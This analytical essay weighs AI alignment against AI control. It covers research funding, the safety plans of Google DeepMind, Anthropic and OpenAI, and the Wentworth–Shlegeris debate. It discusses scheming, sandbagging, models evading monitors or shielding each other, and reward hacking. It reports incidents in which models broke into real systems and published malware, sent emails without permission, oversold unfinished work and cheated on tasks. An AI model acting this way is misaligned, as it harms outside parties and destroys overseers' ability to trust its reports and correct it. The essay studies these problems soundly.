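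Wei Dai doubts that restrained AIs could do the most important part of this work. In the replies to Xu, he argued that alignment has philosophical parts where nobody can easily check an answer, so nobody could trust an unaligned AI's answers. A defender of control replied that much useful alignment work doesn't have this problem, and that a huge amount of AI labour on ordinary experiments might cut the risk to, say, a quarter. That figure is a guess. Dai's objection is serious because people may find it hardest to check the work they most want from restrained AIs.

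Greenblatt also thought that seriously restricting AI scaling immediately would be better, if it were viable, so he disagrees with MIRI partly about whether a halt is achievable. He is worried about the alternative, and in the podcast he put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35%.

Redwood originally insisted on judging restraints only by a model's outward behaviour. It set aside methods that look inside the model because nobody could be sure they would work on a schemer. Shlegeris later called this focus a mistake. It had appealed mainly because it let a lab make a cautious safety argument that outsiders could follow, but he came to think companies probably wouldn't make such arguments anyway. He now wants more control research that uses models' inner workings. This somewhat weakens the case for control, because it matters less that restraints are easy to check if labs don't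 act on the results. Greenblatt likewise thinks he and Shlegeris somewhat overrated the importance of a method being easy to test and improve.

### How the UK and other funders divide their effort

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in November 2023, has one team for control and one for alignment. *Our Research Agenda* justifies each team by the weakness of the other's approach. The control team exists because current alignment methods cannot guarantee that an AI's goals match what people intend. It works mainly on AIs that developers use inside their own companies, where sabotage could do the most damage. The alignment team exists because oversight is likely to become unreliable as AIs grow more capable. It has started with honesty, and wants guarantees that would continue to hold up to superintelligence. This division is close to Redwood's view of which defence suits which systems.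 The agenda gives no budget or headcount for either team.

UK AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that began in July 2025 with over £15 million. Despite its name, the fund also covers control (*The Alignment Project by UK AISI*). *Our priority research areas* lists two goals: first, to prevent AIs from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and second, to design AIs that don't attempt them. Redwood has some influence on the fund through Shlegeris. He helped write its guide to control topics, *Research Areas in AI Control* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025), and sits on its advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

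By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it chose the 60 from more than 800 applications. It did not divide the money between alignment and control. Of the three projects it gave as examples, one aims to make training more predictable, and another is a design for an AI whose reasoning people can inspect. The third, the only one whose title mentions control, uses the economics of incentives and information.

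The list of topics also leans towards alignment. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* gives eleven priority areas, and only one, on monitoring and red teaming, is plainly about control. The others include learning theory, cognitive science and interpretability. Control's share of the funding may not be one eleventh, since areas can receive very different sums and some of the theory may serve both alignment and control. Still, it would be surprising if control had received half the money.

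The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but UK AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It does expect to offer other academic grants. UK AISI has also continued its own control work, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from its Control Red Team, which stress-tests frontier monitors.

Other money goes to neither defence directly. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, has paid for cybersecurity evaluations of AI agents and for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Such tests measure what a model could do without restraints. Redwood Research regards them as a special case of control testing, and a lab can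 use them to judge when it needs restraints, but building those restraints still requires funding.

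## How frontier labs combine the two

The frontier labs have to pay for most of the restraints on their own agents. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say they combine alignment with containment. Of the three leading labs, only Anthropic has published its reasoning in enough detail to compare the two defences risk by risk.

### Google DeepMind: alignment first

Google DeepMind's plan, published in April 2025 as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), has two lines of defence against a misaligned system. The first is to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. The second is to limit the harm if that training fails, by treating the model as an untrusted insider. People often call this second line AI control.

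This plan includes restraints partly because of the systems it covers. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. They also assume that capabilities will not jump without a comparable increase in computing power or research effort, so the company can test its defences on one generation of models before the next arrives. MIRI's main objection to restraints concerns superintelligence. The two therefore disagree less about whether restraints could hold a superintelligence than about whether a lab can safely postpone that problem.

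Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI might plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favoured defences that a lab could quickly add to its existing methods. Approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. This reasoning counts against the kind of theory MIRI used to do, but doesn't settle the choice between alignment and containment, because a lab can also add some alignment training quickly.

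The two lines of defence can also interfere with each other. Shah and colleagues warn that a lab may want to avoid training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A lab may therefore have to forgo some training that would make the model look better in order to keep the monitor as an independent check.

The company's June 2026 roadmap applies the second line of defence to agents working inside Google. Shah and Flynn compare the approach to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can still brake. Alignment is still the primary defence, as it was in 2025, so *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) overstates the change by calling it a pivot away from the field's usual focus on alignment. The restraints have become much more detailed, though, with about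 15 proposed measures.

Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment team, says the second layer is there because the first might fail. "The first line of defense is always to align the AI systems," he told Axios, adding that having several layers is the responsible choice.

It is harder to tell how much of the roadmap is in operation. Four Flynn, the vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that a significant amount was "in place and underway", which could cover finished and half-finished work. The roadmap is labelled version 0.1. Flynn's involvement also matters when measuring the company's effort, because a count of alignment researchers would miss the security staff who build many of the restraints.

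Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, is skeptical of the plan's use of AI systems to supervise other AI systems. She told Axios that oversight fails if the supervising model protects the model it is supervising. Google DeepMind intends to use supervisors it trusts, but it needs a reason to trust them. This kind of containment still depends on the supervisor being aligned, or at least too weak to scheme.

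### What Anthropic's safety argument rests on

Anthropic explains its reasoning in periodic risk reports. In the February *Risk Report* (2026), it considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might take misaligned actions that led to a catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low but not negligible". It examined eight ways this could happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company. For each, it rated how much reassurance came from the model's lack of inclination to do it, and how much from monitoring and related safeguards.

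| Anthropic's rating, February 2026 | Lack of inclination | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 pathways | 0 pathways |
| Moderate | 5 pathways | 5 pathways |
| Weak | 0 pathways | 3 pathways |

Anthropic never rated monitoring above motives, and it rated motives higher on four of the eight pathways. One of the widest gaps was for sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work. A sandbagging model could hold back safety research through many small failures that each look like an ordinary mistake, so restraints would catch little. The ratings are the company's own judgements, and the eight pathways aren't equally dangerous, but Anthropic's argument clearly relied more on motives than on monitoring.

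Much of the evidence about motives came from Anthropic's alignment research. Its researchers had tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce a model with a consistent hidden goal. In one project, they had to train a model further to keep it from readily confessing its objective. Anthropic also pointed out that people had used similar earlier models widely without seeing signs of such a goal.

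Anthropic got some of the evidence by asking its own model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score its training tasks from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to encourage power-seeking or very broad ambitions. None of the tasks the model managed to grade scored above 18. This is a quick way to check many tasks, but it would be of little use if the grader had the flaw Anthropic was looking for.

Anthropic called its safeguards against sabotage "relatively modest". It had several kinds of monitoring and security inside the company, but had not tested its automatic monitors end to end. For outside customers, it relied on users and researchers to report problems and had no other monitoring aimed at sabotage.

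Anthropic thought these safeguards were sufficient largely because Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to get past them. The company found that the model was poor at working out complex plans without leaving visible traces, and at carrying them out over long periods. In the earlier formula, these weaknesses lower the chance that the restraints fail, even if nobody improves them. This benefit shrinks as models become more capable, so a lab that relies on it will need better restraints or better evidence about motives to keep the risk from rising.

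### Whether the balance moved by August

By August, Anthropic had reorganised the argument around eight claims, which it lists in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*. It applied them to Claude Mythos 5 and to an unreleased system called Model 2. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), explains how the claims fit together. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds, and treats the risk from each as a product:

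Risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm the safeguards would miss

This is close to the coding agent formula, with the size of the harm added. The post interprets Anthropic's estimates roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would cause | Share of harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and widespread | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
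| Unknown and limited to certain situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Anthropic's argument about known flaws rests on the flaws causing little harm and on the safeguards catching most of it. It can't rest on the model having good motives throughout, because Anthropic has already seen the flaws. By contrast, Anthropic thinks unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to exist, but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent the catastrophic harm if it did. Scheming could fall into either of the unknown groups. Its most dangerous form is a hidden goal that the model pursues across many situations, and there Anthropic's case still depends mainly on the model not having the goal.

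The balance seems to have shifted a little towards containment. Two of the eight claims concern preventing harm from a misaligned model, and Anthropic had extended its monitoring to more of the work that models do inside the company. But the February and August reports organise the evidence differently, so nobody can tell from them how far the balance moved.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes four measures that Anthropic aims to complete before AI can automate much of its research. They are ambitious security research, logging and analysis of all critical AI development, stronger internal testing of safeguards, and systematic alignment assessment. Only the last is mainly about the AI's motives. Mowshowitz thinks all four together would not be enough.

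Anthropic's most important argument, which is separate from both alignment and containment, is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If that is wrong, a model might pass alignment tests by hiding its goals and also evade monitoring, so both defences could fail together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail too. Research into how well models can hide things might therefore do more good than the same effort spent on either defence alone.

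Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR then examined Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes that they questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The review is a useful check on the reasoning but a weak one on the facts, since METR worked only from what Anthropic had written.

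Mowshowitz himself is inclined to call the risk "medium". He points out that Anthropic failed to notice that its models could reach the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company found out only from a large review of old records, after the trouble at OpenAI.

### What Anthropic concluded from its security incidents

Those tests showed how Anthropic's models behave when an important restraint is missing. In each one, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In four incidents, Claude models got into real systems belonging to other organisations. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise,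 and attacked it anyway.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its operational security and its models' alignment. In its full assessment in September, it called the incidents serious and identified two forms of misalignment, both of which it had already seen in milder form. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The other was recklessness in pursuing its assigned task. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the exercise, so these were not cases of scheming.

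The assessment contains evidence for both defences. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. Configuring them correctly would have taken far fewer resources than retraining the models. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of defence fail, and its follow-up tests suggest that training can help. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before they acted, the newer models correctly described the environment as simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. But if the figures are even roughly right, the newer models behave much better and are still far from safe enough to run without containment.

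The assessment also includes a case in which one flaw weakened both defences. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. Another new type of monitor caught most of the incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic attributes the miss to the same biased reasoning that had led the model to continue. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also not revealed misalignment this severe.

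How a company classifies such a failure can matter outside the company. A misconfiguration means the restraints need repair, whereas a fault in a model's motives raises the question of whether the company should have released the model. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked back the letter. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that this could have been handled better, according to Mowshowitz.

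### OpenAI's 20% promise and what followed

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The other two labs' plans contain no such figure. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within those four years, largely by building an AI that could do alignment research at about the human level. The promise was almost entirely about alignment and included no figure for containment.

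The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%.

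Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the commitment would have been smaller than it seemed. The 20% applied to computing power secured by mid-2023, not to later purchases. If the company's total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been only 2% of it. Outsiders also could not check how much the team received, and learned of the shortfall only when people left or talked to reporters.

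The evidence of how OpenAI now divides its effort between alignment and containment is indirect. Its monitoring of its own agents counts as containment in operation, and its gift to UK AISI's Alignment Project supports both kinds of work, but neither shows how it divides its own staff or computing power. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's restraints had serious gaps, but those could result from spending too little on restraints or from spending the money badly.

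Recent departures suggest that the problem goes beyond the division of effort. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz discusses the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches. Robinson said AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that new rules will not fix this unless their culture changes. OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week. Robinson is one former employee, but he had an unusually good view of the company's safety work. If he is right, moving staff between alignment and containment would achieve little, because a careless company will cut corners on both.

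### Anthropic's delay

A lab can improve both defences by allowing more time to work on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop further capabilities.

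The delay is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than publishing another plan, and it gives staff time to work on both defences before the new model exists. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay to training would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay's value therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic's staff get done in the six weeks.

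### What a lab gets paid for

Labs have a commercial reason to start with alignment. Customers want an agent that follows instructions, tells the truth and doesn't overstep its authority. For example, Anthropic found in February that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission in order to finish a task. Safety researchers and anyone trying to sell the model to a business both want to train that behavior out of it.

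Commercial incentives support only some alignment work, because customers pay for behaviour they can see. An ordinary customer could not tell a schemer from an aligned model, so they would have no reason to pay more for the aligned one. A lab therefore has much less commercial incentive to find out whether its models' good behaviour is genuine than to make them pleasant and reliable.

Restraints usually cost money and slow work down from the first day, while their benefit depends on how much damage an agent could do. A company has a financial reason to install a restraint when:

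p × L × e > C

Here *p* is the yearly chance that the agent causes a serious loss, *L* is the size of the loss to the company, *e* is the share of such losses that the restraint prevents, and *C* is the restraint's yearly cost, including delays. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 and a restraint costing $50,000 a year would prevent 90% of losses. If the coding agent can damage only a test system worth $1 million, the restraint saves an average of $90 a year, far less than it costs. If the agent can expose every customer's records and cost the company $1 billion, the restraint saves an average of $90,000 a year and is worth buying.

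Better alignment can bring that point closer and increase the need for restraints, because people give more access to an agent they trust. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model was its best aligned so far and probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places.

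A lab that relies on this calculation may also buy too little protection, because *L* includes only the company's own losses, and shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. A catastrophe could cost everyone else far more. Incentives are also likely to favour restraints that catch everyday mistakes, which customers notice, over expensive tests against an AI that deliberately tries to get round the restraints.

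Amodei has given examples of restraints that put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, he said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also block some legitimate biology, and that competitors sometimes advertise their looser rules. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Amodei thinks this delay probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. These restraints mainly address misuse by people rather than the model's own motives, but they show that a lab will sometimes accept a large commercial cost.

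Amodei also has a safety argument for limiting such costs. He thinks a company can do far more to raise the industry's standards if its models are among the best. On this view, a restraint that makes Anthropic fall behind could do more harm than good. The argument may be correct, but it is convenient for the company, and it could justify dropping almost any expensive precaution.

A firm commitment would limit how far a company could use this argument, but version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling severe risks, leaves the company a good deal of freedom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the science is moving fast, but it also lets a lab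 reconsider a restraint just when the restraint becomes expensive.

The timing of the labs' work is poor evidence that commercial motives decided the balance between alignment and containment. OpenAI's 2023 promise concerned alignment, and detailed plans for restraining agents came later, once companies were giving those agents real work. Commercial motives could explain that order, but a lab that cared only about safety might have followed it too, since weak models with little access need few restraints.

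### Whether "both" is an answer

Frontier labs usually say they work on both alignment and containment. This is ordinary engineering prudence, and architects who choose fire-resistant materials still include sprinklers for the same reason. Anthropic's incidents show how badly things can go when one of the two defences is missing.

Labs that use both alignment and containment still have to decide how much to spend on each. Google DeepMind describes alignment as its primary defence, but that ranking would fit a budget split 95 to 5 or 55 to 45. It also doesn't determine where the next dollar should go. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of trying to do harm and its restraints have a 20% chance of failing, for an overall risk of 2%. Spending another $1 million on alignment would cut the chance of attempted harm to 9.5% and the overall risk to 1.9%. Spending it on restraints would cut their chance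 of failing to 16% and the overall risk to 1.6%. The lab should then spend the money on restraints, even if it considers alignment the more important defence.

Labs have some reason not to publish a ratio of alignment to containment effort, because much research helps with both, as Shah has pointed out, and the same security engineer may work on restraints for AI agents and on defences against ordinary hackers. A lab could instead say what would make it change the balance. Google DeepMind's roadmap partly does this by tying its restraints to levels of capability.

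Anthropic has been vaguer on at least one danger, that a model might hide flaws in code to help a later misaligned model. It believes it could guard against this and says it would invest the necessary resources if required. Mowshowitz asks when that would be and what it would take, and wants a commitment to act once a stated condition is met. Such a commitment could be easier to check than a share of computing power, provided the lab also published the test results that would trigger it.

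## Which failure the effort should prevent

The value of a safety team's work depends partly on how much of the risk of catastrophe comes from the failure it works on. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that deliberate subversion by early systems, which is Redwood Research's main focus, accounts for only a small part of the risk, so most control research would achieve little even if it succeeded.

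### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, observes that in practice control research deals only with deliberate scheming, and only in early transformative AI. He simplifies the future into two stages, early transformative AI followed by superintelligence, and argues as follows:

1. Superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody solves some hard alignment problems before building it.
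2. Early transformative AI is much weaker, so it is unlikely to cause the catastrophe itself.
3. The early systems matter mainly because labs will ask them to solve those alignment problems.
4. The likeliest way for this to go wrong is research that looks right and isn't, with no intent to deceive anyone.
5. Restraints against deliberate subversion do not catch such research.

He calls the bad research "slop". In the disaster he considers most typical, a lab notices that its new AI can speed up research, and its alignment team sets the AI to work on superintelligence. The AI produces something that looks fine at first glance. The team has only worked on near-term systems and can't judge the answer. It also can't test the answer by building a superintelligence without risking everyone's death. The lab decides it has a solution and goes ahead, then learns too late that it was wrong.

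Wentworth gives several variants. A flattering AI might argue that the team's favourite ideas will work. A researcher might ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get arguments that sound convincing but have a fatal gap, since convincing arguments are easier to find than correct ones. Even if someone established that the AI isn't scheming, that wouldn't be evidence that its answer is right. Adding stages between the early systems and superintelligence doesn't remove the problem, because each generation has to get the next one to do sound alignment work.

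He says many researchers put the chance of doom between 2% and 20% because they think an early AI is that likely to scheme successfully. He thinks the range is sensible for early scheming but leaves out most of the danger.

The argument has a gap as advice about where to put researchers. One commenter pointed out that in some of the variants the lab's leaders ignore or misuse their safety team, which no research programme can fix, and that the other variants would spoil most alignment research too. Wentworth replied that leaders and regulators find it much easier to act well in a field that people understand deeply, such as electrical engineering, but he agreed that other kinds of safety research share the problem to some extent. His argument therefore supports work that would let people recognise a correct solution for superintelligence, but it gives control researchers little reason to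 switch to improving how today's chatbots behave.

### What Shlegeris answered

Shlegeris replied under Wentworth's post that it was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. Preventing early schemers from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale seemed good to him on almost any view of what comes later. He admitted he had never justified a figure for how much this matters. Doing so would take a detailed forecast, including whether escaped AIs might push developers into building superintelligences they couldn't control.

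He also defined control differently, to include getting useful research out of an AI that is scheming. Redwood had mostly studied sudden, concentrated catastrophes because they were simpler, but it hoped to do more work on getting research from scheming AIs. Getting good research out of an AI that isn't scheming is a separate problem, which he also wanted people to work on.

Control research has since moved in the direction he described. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that models could already do deliberately poor work on experiments and research decisions without simple monitors detecting it. Its *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, from June 2026, offers a way to test training methods against scheming models that withhold effort on alignment research. This work answers the complaint that control ignores research, but only when an AI spoils the research on purpose.

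Shlegeris argued that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. Wentworth thought they were unlikely to be scheming enough, or competently enough, for that to be the main obstacle. He gave several possible reasons: the systems that matter may arrive before there are huge numbers of brilliant ones, reading their reasoning may be enough, or the AIs may fail to cooperate. He also warned against taking consistent answers as a sign of truth, because a model that learned to repeat the experts' mistake when they approved of it in training will give the same wrong answer each time.

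About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the crux of their disagreement. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had argued the point in any depth, and Wentworth was content to leave it there. The exchange shows where they disagree but gives an outsider little reason to side with either.

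### How the split of risk changes the allocation

Imagine 100 futures that end in catastrophe, sorted by cause. In some, an early AI schemes successfully. In others, a lab trusts wrong research that nobody falsified. The rest fail later, for instance because one lab has a sound solution and a careless rival builds superintelligence without it. A funder has nine teams, and each can work on one cause. Suppose that one team halves the catastrophes from its cause, two teams cut them to a third, and so on. The number left is then:

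s / (1 + a) + w / (1 + b) + l / (1 + c), where a + b + c = 9

Here *s*, *w* and *l* are the catastrophes caused by scheming, wrong research and later failure, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the teams working on each.

| Early scheming | Wrong research | Later failure | Best allocation of teams, in the same order | Catastrophes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 5, 3, 1 | 22.5 |
| 25 | 45 | 30 | 2, 4, 3 | 24.8 |
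| 5 | 65 | 30 | 1, 5, 3 | 20.8 |

The bottom row is closest to Wentworth's view, and even there one team works on restraints. That team prevents 2.5 catastrophes, while a sixth team on wrong research would prevent only about 1.5. The middle row counts 20 of the 65 cases of wrong research as deliberate sabotage, which doubles the number of teams on restraints. So whether an AI spoils research on purpose or by mistake affects whom a funder should hire, even if the bad research looks the same.

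The table overstates the value of restraints in one way, because a world that escapes early scheming still has to survive the superintelligence stage. A commenter replying to Wentworth accounted for this with invented numbers, putting the risk at 10% in the early stage and 99% in the later one. The commenter supposed that spending $1 billion on control would cut the early risk to 5%, while spending $1 billion on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%.

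| Extra spending | Chance of surviving both stages |
|---|---|
| None | 90% × 1% = 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% × 1% = 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% × 2% = 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both were worth billions and that the model was not an argument against control. Yet money spent on alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as money spent on control, which supports Wentworth's ranking. The gap depends heavily on pessimism about superintelligence. If the later risk were 20% and $1 billion could halve it, alignment would add 9 percentage points and control 4. Someone with that outlook could reasonably fund both on a similar scale, and might rank control first if progress there turned out to be easier.

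### Whether people can check an AI's alignment research

Shlegeris's plan to get research out of scheming AIs is most useful if people can tell good research from bad. Wei Dai, who doubts that anyone can check the philosophical parts of alignment, described relying on restrained AIs as a bet that no such parts exist. In the replies to *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, he predicted that labs would use restrained AIs to restrain stronger ones, and that the situation would grow more fragile each time. He has similar doubts about alignment methods that work only on weak systems, but thinks they might teach people something about the harder problem, so he would still rank imperfect alignment work above control.

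Greenblatt proposed aiming lower than superintelligence, at successors trustworthy enough to take over decisions. These AIs would have to outperform top human experts in every relevant field, including philosophy. He thought it difficult but possible to become reasonably confident of reaching that point through ordinary experiments on a huge scale. One experiment would test the AIs in conceptual fields where people already know the answers. Mark Xu hoped to leave the philosophically confusing questions for a long period of reflection, and to use control to help keep humanity's options open until then.

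This lower target makes the problem easier but does not quite remove it. An AI that reasons well about questions with known answers may do worse on questions where nobody can check its answers. Oliver Habryka raised a related worry in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, that people may be unable to get an AI to use much of its ability. Language models are far better than humans at predicting the next word of a text, but nobody knows how to direct that skill at most other tasks. An AI might therefore be more competent at pursuing its own aims than at doing the research people ask of it.

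In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argue that automated research could mislead a lab disastrously even if none of the AIs were scheming. They focus on the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to scheme. Making that estimate requires judging how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts what a model will do in the world, and how much separate studies rely on the same assumptions. These judgements have no clear criteria for success, and people make them badly.

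Studies that share a wrong assumption can all miss the same schemer. Suppose that ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million times. If they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong and misleads them all, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. Training also rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

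Most sciences recover from such errors because a later experiment exposes them, but here that experiment could be the deployment of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, though they think both still have serious open problems. Labs could train AIs on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't check, or they could break hard judgements into easier ones. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how often a lab would go wrong, but restraints would do very little about the failure they describe.

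Experiments by Anthropic researchers show that AIs can already do alignment research when success can be scored. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisor. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgements. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had trained on the right answers. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 in five, at a cost of about $18,000.

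The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another top method brought no measurable improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on a production model. The agents also found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem, none of which the team had predicted. The team could still understand the agents' ideas, and spent far less time checking them than it would have spent coming up with them. It expects the ideas to become harder to understand and check if training rewards only results.

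Later that year, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best method did better than those proposed by experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which the humans had proposed methods. That comparison favours the agents, who could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the 28 humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training.

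These results rule out the broad claim that AI can produce only slop in alignment research. They fit Wentworth's narrower claim that slop will persist wherever people can't check the work. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly to avoid the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and they warn that no benchmark exists for faults that nobody has thought of. Their agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, but the checks caught these attempts and none became a reported method.

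The experiments do affect where people should work. If agents can improve any safety score for a few dollars an hour, an extra person can add more by designing tests worth passing, or by working on questions that testing can't settle, than by looking for another method. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving to test design.

### Whether current models scheme or make mistakes

Greenblatt has moved closer to Wentworth's position. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he reports that on large tasks that were hard to check, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, left parts of it undone and sometimes cheated without making that clear. Their write-ups could fool other copies of the model that he used as reviewers. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and doubts that it reflects a coherent goal or intentional sabotage. He mainly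 blames training in which graders can't properly check the work and so reward whatever looks good.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought the main problem might be blatant cheating. He now thinks AI is more likely heading for "Slopolis", his name for a situation in which even highly capable AIs do sloppy work and make it look good. He considers this worry close to Wentworth's, though he is more hopeful that people in the labs will notice and act. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be much rarer within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but thought it very likely to persist on questions where experts disagree.

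His evidence is mostly personal experience of pushing models to their limits, but company tests support his view. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues collected on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and 29% of GPT-5.5's samples included a false claim that the task was finished.

Greenblatt still considers scheming a risk, because the same flawed training could produce it. Training may reward a model for cheating while the company drops any model that visibly cheats its customers, and a schemer would do well under both pressures. Redwood Research would also expect more scheming if models began to reason in a form that people cannot read, and Greenblatt thinks that change is likely to happen before AI fully automates AI research. Today's sloppiness is therefore only weak evidence about the systems that will do the most important alignment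 work.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail consistently or at random. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and divided the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

"The Hot Mess of AI" divides models' errors into bias, a consistent pull towards the same wrong outcome, and variance, the scatter between attempts. It calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This share rose in all the frontier models tested as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The paper expects future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. It suggests that this makes work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, relatively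 more important.

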